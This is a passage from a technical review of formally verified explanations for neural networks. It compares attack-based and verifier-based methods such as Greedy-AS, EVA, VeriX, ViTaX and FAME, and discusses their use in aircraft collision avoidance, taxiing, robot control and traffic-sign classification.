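Accuracy was 0.15 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on MNIST, but 1.96 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points lower on ImageNet. Training also took longer, with ImageNet taking 80 hours instead of 21 and CIFAR-10 taking almost seven times as long.

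In a summary for ICLR 2025, Bassan and colleagues claim that their method gives significantly smaller and significantly more faithful explanations than the older methods, but it did both only on MNIST. Gradient search was more faithful on CIFAR-10, and both gradient search and Anchors were more faithful on ImageNet, though with far larger explanations. SIS gave smaller but less faithful explanations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

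Another problem with the comparison is that Bassan and colleagues ran the older methods on networks with ordinary training, but the new method on a network trained against the attack later used to test it. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a more robust network instead of a better choice of pixels. Running Anchors on the same network, or fixing an equal number of random pixels, would separate the two effects.

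On MNIST, the choice of pixels seems to matter very little. Gradient search fixed 17 times as many pixels as SIS but had slightly lower faithfulness. Another network, trained with randomly drawn pixel values instead of attacks, marked only about five of the 784 pixels, but its output stayed the same under attack for 98.85% of images. For many of these images, the output might stay the same with no pixels fixed. The empty set would then be the minimal explanation, and the 11 or so pixels that the main network marks would be unnecessary. Bassan and colleagues do not report the empty set's faithfulness.

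They also trained CIFAR-10 networks at other radii. Faithfulness fell from 99.3% at radius 0.01 to 68.1% at 0.5, where accuracy was 14 points lower than with ordinary training. The average explanation shrank from 10.2% of the pixels at 0.01 to 0.9% at 0.05, then grew to 13.0% at 0.12. For a single network, the smallest sufficient set cannot shrink as the radius grows. But each radius had its own network, and the marked sets need not be the smallest, so these sizes are weak evidence of how the radius affects an explanation.

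The published ImageNet pictures make the explanations look larger than they are. Single pixels are hard to see, so Bassan and colleagues show each marked pixel with the 5-by-5 block around it. The visible area is up to 25 times the size of the set they tested.

### What a failed attack proves

The ICLR summary describes faithfulness as "% sufficiency", but it is only an upper limit on the percentage of explanations that are truly sufficient, because the attack can miss counterexamples. Finding a counterexample proves that an explanation is not a robust sufficient reason, so the ImageNet result shows that at least 19% of the explanations are not sufficient. It does not show how many of the other 81% are.

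Gradient attacks can miss even simple counterexamples. Suppose a network has one free feature with the value 0, the radius is 0.12, and the predicted class leads by

$$m = 0.1 - 10\max(0, z - 0.1)$$

At $z = 0.12$ the lead is −0.1, so the output changes. But when $z$ is below 0.1, the lead is constant, so its gradient is zero and the attack stays where it started. Only about 8% of random starting points are above 0.1, so the attack misses the counterexample about 92% of the time. A verifier would split the problem at $z = 0.1$ and find the counterexample immediately.

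The attack's settings matter too. According to the paper's appendix, the attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.1 inside a ball that is 0.24 wide. A pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. In a linear classifier, the worst case moves every free pixel to an edge, and this attack would lower the score on average by only about two-thirds of the largest possible drop. With 100 free pixels of weight 1 and a margin of 10, the score can drop by 12, which changes the output. The attack would typically lower it by only about 8, so it would almost never find a counterexample.

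The appendix is inconsistent about this, because another table lists the same CIFAR-10 result under a step size of 5/255, or about 0.02. With that step, the attack would achieve nearly the full drop on a linear classifier. As printed, the attack also pushes the input away from the correct label, but sufficiency concerns the label the network returned. If the network has misclassified an image, making the correct label even less likely may not change its output.

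Random sampling gives a statistical bound on how often the output changes under the chosen distribution. A failed attack gives no such bound, because the points it tries lie along one path through the ball and are not independent draws. But attacks search for the worst case, so they can find failures that random draws would almost never hit.

### Measuring how far an explanation holds

Attacks can also estimate the largest radius at which a set is sufficient. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, define the robustness of a set of features $S$ as the size of the smallest change to those features that alters the output:

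$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\mathbf{d}} \|\mathbf{d}\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) \ne f(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ and } \ d_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

If the explanation fixes $A$, the robustness of the free features, $\epsilon^*_{\bar A}$, is the limiting radius of $A$. This radius should be large for a good explanation. Hsieh and colleagues also want the robustness of $A$ itself to be small, so that slight changes to the chosen features can alter the output. This second measure is closer to a contrastive explanation, and a set can do well on it without being sufficient.

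Hsieh and colleagues estimate both measures with attacks. An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample but never underestimate it, while a verifier can prove a distance within which there is none. In the linear classifier with weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$ and margin 2.2, $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient up to a radius of about 0.66 under the $l_2$ norm. An attack that changes only $x_2$ finds a counterexample at 0.73. Taking 0.73 as the limit would wrongly imply that $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient at radius 0.7. Hsieh and colleagues note that their measures would also work with verifiers, but they chose attacks because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

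To build explanations, they add features one at a time, choosing those that most improve the measure. The simplest version tests each feature separately and can miss features that matter only together. Their improved version, Greedy-AS, tests random groups of features and fits a linear regression to estimate each feature's average contribution.

They ranked features on 100 inputs per dataset, fixed increasing numbers of the top-ranked features and computed the area under the resulting curve of $\epsilon^*_{\bar A}$. Greedy-AS had an area of 98.0 on MNIST, compared with 93.2 for the best of seven other explanation methods and 64.4 for a random ranking. It also led on ImageNet and on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. As they acknowledge, this is unsurprising because Greedy-AS optimises this measure. They used the same attack to build and evaluate the ranking, so any weakness in the attack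 affects both steps.

Greedy-AS marks black background pixels as well as white strokes. For a 7, it marks the upper left to explain why the digit is not a 9, because a stroke there would close the loop.

### Verified bounds that rank pixels

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, replace the attacks with bound propagation. They object that a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists, and that Greedy-AS can need more than 50,000 attacks for one explanation. Their method, EVA, starts from how far another class could overtake the predicted class $c$ anywhere in the ball $B$:

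$$\overline{\text{AO}}(B) = \max_{j \ne c} \overline{s}_j(B) - \underline{s}_c(B)$$

The bars mark verified upper and lower limits on the scores. If the result is below zero, no allowed change can alter the output. EVA then fixes a group of pixels $u$, recomputes the result for the smaller region $B_u$, and uses the difference as the group's importance:

$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{\text{AO}}(B) - \overline{\text{AO}}(B_u)$$

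EVA covers the whole ball, but its ranking has no guarantee. It ranks features by the difference between two upper limits, and that difference can be too large or too small. Suppose the predicted class's lead falls by $|x_1 - x_2|$ and by $1.5\,(x_3 - 1)$, the input is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the $l_\infty$ radius is 1. Fixing $x_1$ actually reduces the largest possible fall by 1, and fixing $x_3$ reduces it by 1.5. If two ReLU units compute $|x_1 - x_2|$ and EVA uses simple interval bounds, the bounds allow both units to reach their maximum at once, which is impossible. The computed reduction for $x_1$ is then 2, so EVA ranks it above $x_3$. Linear bounds would give the correct order here.

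Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds lead to higher scores, and in their experiments the tightest bounds gave the best explanations on MNIST. But the Forward method did slightly worse than interval propagation on all four measures of explanation quality, even though its bounds were much tighter.

EVA also never tests whether its top-ranked pixels are sufficient together. It divides an image into a 12-by-12 grid and scores each cell separately. Computing the bound once more with all the top cells fixed could certify the set, if the result were below zero. For ImageNet, the bounds themselves are not guaranteed, because Fel and colleagues estimate the range of values in a late layer by sampling and propagate bounds only through the rest of the network. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the true range may be wider.

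The comparison between EVA and Greedy-AS uses the smallest change to the chosen pixels that alters the output, where lower is better. The times are for 500 explanations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.061, 335 s | 0.013, 4,618 s | 0.612, 18,005 s |
| EVA | 0.069, 1.3 s | 0.025, 12.7 s | 0.758, 6,454 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.071, 0.04 s | 0.026, 0.16 s | 0.769, 0.36 s |

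EVA was much faster than Greedy-AS, but on the table's measure it barely beat the plain gradient, which ranks pixels by how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each and needs far less computation. EVA did better on other measures and had the best results on MNIST when random values replaced the top-ranked pixels. Fel and colleagues suggest that Greedy-AS has an advantage in the table because the measure uses the same attack as Greedy-AS. The table is weak evidence about sufficiency, because the test changes the chosen pixels instead of holding them fixed.

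### Checking a candidate with a verifier

A program can combine attacks with a verifier without weakening the guarantee if it draws conclusions from an attack only when the attack succeeds, because each success produces a real counterexample. *FAME* (2026) uses attacks this way, after computing verified bounds and before running its exact verifier. FaVeX, the program in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), does the same within each query.

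*FAME*'s results give a rare measure of how often attacks miss counterexamples.

| Network | Features left after bounds | Undecided after attacks | Final explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225 | 44 | 224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122 | 104 | 114 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 333 | 12 | 333 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322 | 220 | 322 |

On the convolutional GTSRB network, the attacks failed for 220 features on average, and the verifier then freed none of them. If the final explanations are minimal, as *FAME* claims, each of these features had a counterexample that the attacks missed. On the fully connected GTSRB network, the attacks settled all but 12 of the 333 features. How strongly a failed attack suggests that no counterexample exists therefore depends heavily on the network.

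Neither *FAME* nor FaVeX starts from a set that a network has learned to mark, and Bassan and colleagues test their marked sets only with attacks. Starting formal verification from a marked set could save many queries. For an MNIST digit with 11 marked pixels, one query could establish whether those pixels are sufficient. If they are, 11 more queries could remove any unnecessary ones, whereas the deletion algorithm needs 784 queries because it starts with every pixel. The first query would be hard, because almost every pixel can vary.

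If the marked set fails, the deletion algorithm can still use the marks by testing the unmarked features first. A poor mark makes the search slower and the explanation longer, but the explanation is still guaranteed to be sufficient. In the linear classifier with weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$, margin 2.2 and $l_\infty$ radius 0.4, a network that marks $x_1$ gives the smallest explanation after one query. If it marks $x_3$ instead, the check fails, and testing $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and then $x_3$ gives $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, which is sufficient but three times as long.

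Training could also replace the attack, which underestimates the worst loss in the ball, with a verified upper bound on that loss, as certified training does. Reducing this bound would make the marked sets easier to prove sufficient.

For now, formally checking these explanations is realistic only for small networks. The MNIST network has 192 hidden units, close to the size that FaVeX can handle in under a minute per explanation. For CIFAR-10, the marked sets leave 87% of the pixels free at radius 0.12, whereas *FAME*'s bounds freed less than half of the pixels on a smaller residual network, at a radius one-fifteenth as large. The ImageNet explanations save the most time but are also the hardest to verify, because the network has millions of ReLU activations, far more than any network that FaVeX or *FAME* has explained.

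## What has been shown in aviation, driving and medicine?

Most experiments so far have explained networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. A few studies have used networks or data from aviation, robotics and driving. These studies vary in how closely they resemble real use, and some prove something other than a robust sufficient reason.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Huang and Marques-Silva computed explanations for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories, such as a strong left turn. Each has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers.

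For each network, they picked three random points and looked for one minimal reason at radius 0.05 and another at 0.1. Each explanation took five queries, and each could run for up to 4,800 seconds, so one explanation could take more than six and a half hours.

The study was meant to show that the method scales to networks of this size, and it shows that a verifier can produce such explanations for ACAS Xu. The main text reports running times, which were longer at the larger radius, but not which inputs the explanations contained, so what an engineer would learn from them remains unclear.

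These explanations could be quite informative. If each input is scaled so that its range has length 1, a radius of 0.05 lets a bearing with a 360-degree range vary by 18 degrees in either direction. An explanation containing only the distance and the bearing would prove that errors of up to 5% of the range in the other three inputs could not change the advisory. With five inputs there are only 32 possible sets of fixed features, so an engineer could test them all and find every minimal reason. An input that appeared in no minimal reason would never need to be fixed, although it could still affect the advisory once other inputs had changed.

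The experiment's three balls cover at most 0.003% of the input space, since on the same scale a ball of radius 0.05 fills at most $0.1^5$, or one hundred-thousandth, of it. The points were random combinations of input values rather than recorded encounters, so some may describe situations that rarely occur.

### Aircraft taxiing

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on TaxiNet, a task in which a network uses pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft's right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrinks the rest to a grey image of 27 by 54 pixels, which gives 1,458 features.

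The network returns a distance in metres instead of a class, so the definition needs an allowed change $\delta$ in the output:

$$|f(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}) - f(\mathbf{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z} \text{ with } \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The radius was 5% of the brightness range. The main text does not give $\delta$, which matters as much as the radius. For a linear model and an $l_\infty$ ball, the fixed features are sufficient exactly when

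$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in \bar A} |w_i| \le \delta$$

Doubling $\delta$ therefore has the same effect as halving $\epsilon$. If brightness limits play no role, the condition doesn't depend on the image, so every image has the same minimal explanations. A network's slopes differ between images, so its explanations can differ, but a reader still needs to know $\delta$ to interpret them. The value of $\delta$ should come from the controller, as the largest change in the estimate that would do no harm.

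The guarantee also covers only the network's estimate, not the aircraft's true position. In one of the six published examples, the aircraft was 1.75 metres from the centreline and the network estimated 1.55 metres. With a $\delta$ of 0.5 metres, the estimate could fall to 1.05 metres without breaking the guarantee, an error of 0.7 metres. To bound the position error, a safety engineer would have to add the network's ordinary error to $\delta$.

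The explanations mark the more distant line on the taxiway and much of the centreline. Some also include the bottom middle of the image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network using both the presence and the absence of the centreline. This seems plausible, but they based the interpretation on a few images and did not test it separately.

VeriX analysed stored images one at a time, and no controller used the estimates to steer, although the paper's heading calls the experiment a "deployment". In a working system, each estimate affects the steering and therefore the next image. If the estimate is always half a metre off and the controller steers until the estimate is zero, the aircraft settles half a metre from the centreline even though every estimate is within the allowed change, a problem that explaining one image at a time cannot reveal.

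### Controllers that act over several steps

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, explain a whole sequence of decisions instead. Suppose a controller passes through the states $\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_k$ and takes the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_k$. An explanation chooses a set $A_i$ of fixed features for each step. Let $T(\mathbf{z}_i, f(\mathbf{z}_i), \mathbf{z}_{i+1})$ mean that the state $\mathbf{z}_{i+1}$ can follow $\mathbf{z}_i$ when the controller takes the action $f(\mathbf{z}_i)$. The sets are sufficient if, for all states $\mathbf{z}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{z}_k$,

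$$\left(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(\mathbf{z}_i, f(\mathbf{z}_i), \mathbf{z}_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{z}_i)_{A_i} = (\mathbf{x}_i)_{A_i}\right) \rightarrow \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} f(\mathbf{z}_i) = a_i$$

The free features can take any value that the transition rules allow, not only values within an epsilon-ball, so these are unrestricted sufficient reasons with constraints.

The transition rules can make explanations much shorter. If a robot's target never moves, fixing its coordinates at the first step also fixes them at every later step. Separate explanations for each step could repeat the same coordinates.

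Bassan and colleagues tested controllers for two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves around a grid using eight inputs, including its position, the target's position and obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a real robot platform whose controller has nine inputs, including laser distance readings. The GridWorld runs had 6 to 14 steps and the TurtleBot runs had 6 to 8. Bassan and colleagues also explained the opening steps of each run, at every possible length, which gave 931 GridWorld cases and 647 TurtleBot cases.

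One method copies the network once for each step and explains all the copies together, which is slow. A faster method starts with every feature fixed at every step, then frees features one step at a time, from the earliest to the latest. While all later states are fixed, the action at the current step must change before any later action can change, so each query needs only one copy of the network.

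Bassan and colleagues use contrastive explanations to find a smallest explanation. They look for features that could change the action at one step, then work backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow those changes.

| Method, GridWorld | Guarantee | Average features | Average time | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | sufficient | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% |
| All steps at once | minimal | 33 | 304 s | 98% |
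| One step after another | minimal | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% |
| Backwards from contrastive explanations | smallest | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% |

The averages include only the cases that each method solved. In one eight-step run with 64 features in total, five were enough to fix the whole path. The five were some of the agent's location readings from the first step and one sensor reading from the sixth.

Of these studies, only this one includes the effect of one decision on the next. But its controllers have fewer than ten inputs per step, far fewer than a camera image has. The guarantee also depends on the transition rules, so it no longer applies if a real robot's wheels slip in a way the rules do not allow.

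Adding an epsilon-ball would also require choosing which states it limits. If it limits only the first state, small differences may grow until later states are far from the original run. If it limits every state, the test excludes any run that drifts out of the ball, which may be the kind of run an engineer is worried about.

### Traffic signs and one dangerous mistake

At a radius of 0.5%, VeriX's traffic-sign explanations mostly mark what is inside the sign, such as the arrow on a "keep right" sign or the number on a speed limit, and leave most of the surroundings free to vary. This doesn't show that the network ignores the surroundings, because changes of up to 0.5% are too small to see.

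VeriX also treats all wrong classes alike, although some mistakes are much worse than others. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stop sign, which could cause a crash if classified as a 60 km/h speed limit but may do little harm if classified as "no passing". Their program, ViTaX, therefore lets the user name the dangerous class.

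ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous class $t$. It then looks for the longest list $A$ from the top of this ranking for which it can prove

$$s_c(\mathbf{z}) > s_t(\mathbf{z}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z} \text{ with } \mathbf{z}_{\bar A} = \mathbf{x}_{\bar A} \text{ and } \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $c$ is the original class. The roles of the features are the reverse of those in a robust sufficient reason. The features in $A$ can move, and all the others stay fixed. In the terms used so far, the features that ViTaX leaves out of its explanation are the ones that are sufficient, and only against class $t$.

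The two kinds of explanation can contain the same feature but mean opposite things. The table compares them for the linear classifier with weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$ and margin 2.2, under the $l_\infty$ norm.

| Radius | Smallest robust sufficient reason (held fixed) | ViTaX explanation (allowed to move) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $\emptyset$ | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4\}$ |
| 0.4 | $\{x_1\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ |
| 0.5 | $x_1$ and any one other feature | $\emptyset$ |

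At radius 0.4, the robust sufficient reason means that the output stays the same if $x_1$ is fixed and the other features vary, while the ViTaX explanation means that it stays the same if only $x_1$ varies. An empty robust sufficient reason shows that the classifier is locally robust, whereas an empty ViTaX explanation shows that changing the top-ranked feature alone may produce the dangerous class.

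The proof also doesn't rule out a change to some other class, because ViTaX compares only the original class with the dangerous one. A stop sign could still be classified as "no passing". Wang and colleagues describe an optional condition that requires the dangerous class's highest possible score to exceed that of every remaining class. Together with the main condition, this would rule out all other classes, but they did not use it in their evaluation.

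Each longer list contains all the shorter ones, so ViTaX can use binary search and needs only about ten queries for an MNIST digit. Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX on 100 correctly classified images per dataset.

| | VeriX, MNIST | ViTaX, MNIST | VeriX, GTSRB | ViTaX, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the explanation | 472 | 121 | 765 | 31 |
| Time per image | 700 s | 12 s | 1,536 s | 47 s |
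| Dangerous class avoided after replacing the other features | 99% | 97% | 93% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues count ViTaX's smaller explanations as an advantage, but a smaller ViTaX explanation has a weaker guarantee because fewer features can move. On MNIST, ViTaX's average proof lets 121 pixels move and holds the other 663 fixed, while VeriX's average explanation lets 312 pixels move and rules out every other class. ViTaX's pixels are more sensitive, which partly offsets the weaker guarantee, but the two methods' explanation sizes should not be compared directly.

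The last row of the table comes from a different test, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues held the features in each explanation fixed and replaced all the others with values from images of the dangerous class, 500 times per explanation. On GTSRB, 30% of the replacements produced the dangerous class when ViTaX's features were held fixed. ViTaX's formal guarantee doesn't apply to these replacements, because it covers only changes to the features in the explanation.

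The same row gives some evidence about VeriX outside the ball, which VeriX's comparison with Anchors did not. When the pixels in VeriX's explanations were held fixed, 7% of the replacements on GTSRB and 1% on MNIST still produced the dangerous class. These rates are fairly low, but those explanations included most of the pixels, and the test did not count changes to any other class.

For networks with up to about 690,000 parameters, Wang and colleagues used another solver, CP-Star, which took about a minute per MNIST image. The paper they cite for CP-Star is on probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results may not carry a strict guarantee. In their comparison of solvers on a small network, the exact solver found explanations of 129.7 features on average, which should be the largest that are safe for the given ranking. CP-Star's averaged 130.3. If both solvers ran on the same images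 with the same ranking, CP-Star must have accepted at least one explanation that was too large to be safe.

Naming a dangerous class would also be useful for robust sufficient reasons. A program could hold a set of features fixed and prove that no allowed change to the others makes the network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. This requires one comparison instead of one for every other class, and the sets could be smaller because the condition is weaker. The proof would still apply to only one image of one sign. None of these traffic-sign experiments involved a moving car or a sequence of images.

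### Medicine

There is much less evidence from medicine. Wu and colleagues use a dermatology diagnosis model as an example but did not compute explanations for such a model, and Wang and colleagues name medical image analysis as future work.

Some of the experiments described earlier used tables of medical data on breast cancer, diabetes and Parkinson's disease, but only to compare explanation methods. They do not show whether an explanation would help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis.

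A more clinical study could set each feature's radius to the known error of its laboratory test. If the explanation contained only one test result, and that result was exact, errors within these limits in the other results could not change the model's output. A doctor might then decide to repeat that test first. If the explanation was empty, no combination of such errors could change the output, so no test would need to be repeated to check the output.

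### Explanation size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation might also be useful, even if nobody looks at the features in it. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VeriX+, reports that explanation size helps detect both incorrect predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

This could work because, for the linear classifier at $l_\infty$ radius 0.4, the number of features in the smallest explanation depends only on the margin.

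| Margin | Features in the smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| above 4 | 0 |
| above 2, up to 4 | 1 |
| above 0.8, up to 2 | 2 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.8 | 3 |
| up to 0.4 | 4 |

An input close to the boundary between classes has a small margin and therefore a large explanation. If the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, a large explanation is a sign that the output may be wrong. But in this case the size is a coarser version of the margin, which takes only one run of the model to calculate. For a network, the size also depends on how the scores change around the input, so it could add information. To be a better warning than the network's own confidence, it would have to detect more errors at the same rate of false alarms.

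Explanation size would also not reveal confident mistakes. In this example, any prediction with a margin above 4 has an empty explanation, whether or not it is correct. Unfamiliar inputs can have large margins too. If every feature is far above its usual range, the linear classifier's score is very high and the explanation is empty, even though the classifier has never been tested on such an input.

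A warning threshold based on explanation size would have to be set for one particular version of the program that computes the explanations. In Wu and colleagues' original VeriX experiments, the average MNIST explanation had 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one. It had 294 with the complete verifier and a random traversal order. The network and the radius were the same each time, so a threshold chosen for one version could raise constant false alarms in another.

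Speed is another obstacle. In *FAME*'s tests on small networks, VeriX+ took up to three minutes per image. That may be acceptable for reviewing stored cases, but a car or an aircraft would need the warning much sooner.

### What an engineer could use in a safety argument

Debugging is probably the most practical use today. When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can run the network on it and see the output change, so they do not have to trust the verifier. They can also add the counterexample to the tests that every later version of the network must pass.

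Explanations could also help a reviewer decide what to investigate. If the explanation for a stop sign consisted mostly of pixels from the trees behind it, the reviewer would have good reason to examine the training images. An explanation without background pixels is a weaker reason to skip that check, because it shows only that small changes to the background could not alter this output while the fixed pixels kept their values.

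For a system with known sensor errors, a robust sufficient reason can support a narrow but exact claim. In collision avoidance, an engineer could show that errors in the other aircraft's speed, up to a stated limit, would not change the advisory in a particular encounter. The claim would rarely apply to a later encounter, because the distance and bearing would almost never have exactly the same values again. It would be much more reusable if the engineer proved it for small ranges of the fixed inputs, as in the version with two radii.

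None of these results shows that the network's output is correct. Wu and colleagues note that VeriX produces an explanation whether or not the network's prediction is accurate. If a network reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, a program can still prove that certain pixels are sufficient for that mistake. Engineers need separate evidence about the network's accuracy, its behavior on inputs outside the ball, and how the rest of the vehicle responds to an error.

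It is also unclear whether people make better decisions with these explanations. The experiments on aircraft, robots and traffic signs measured such things as running time, explanation size and the stability of the output, and the researchers themselves interpreted what the pictures reveal. Wang and colleagues write that user studies with domain experts are still needed to test whether their explanations help people validate models and trust them appropriately.

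One way to test this would be to give engineers several networks, some with a planted fault, such as a dependence on a mark in the corner of the image. Some engineers would receive robust sufficient reasons, others a map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and others only the network and its test results. The study could compare how many faults each group found, how long they took, and how often they rejected a sound network. It should also check whether the engineers know which features the proof holds fixed, since someone who confused a VeriX explanation with one from ViTaX would draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof.
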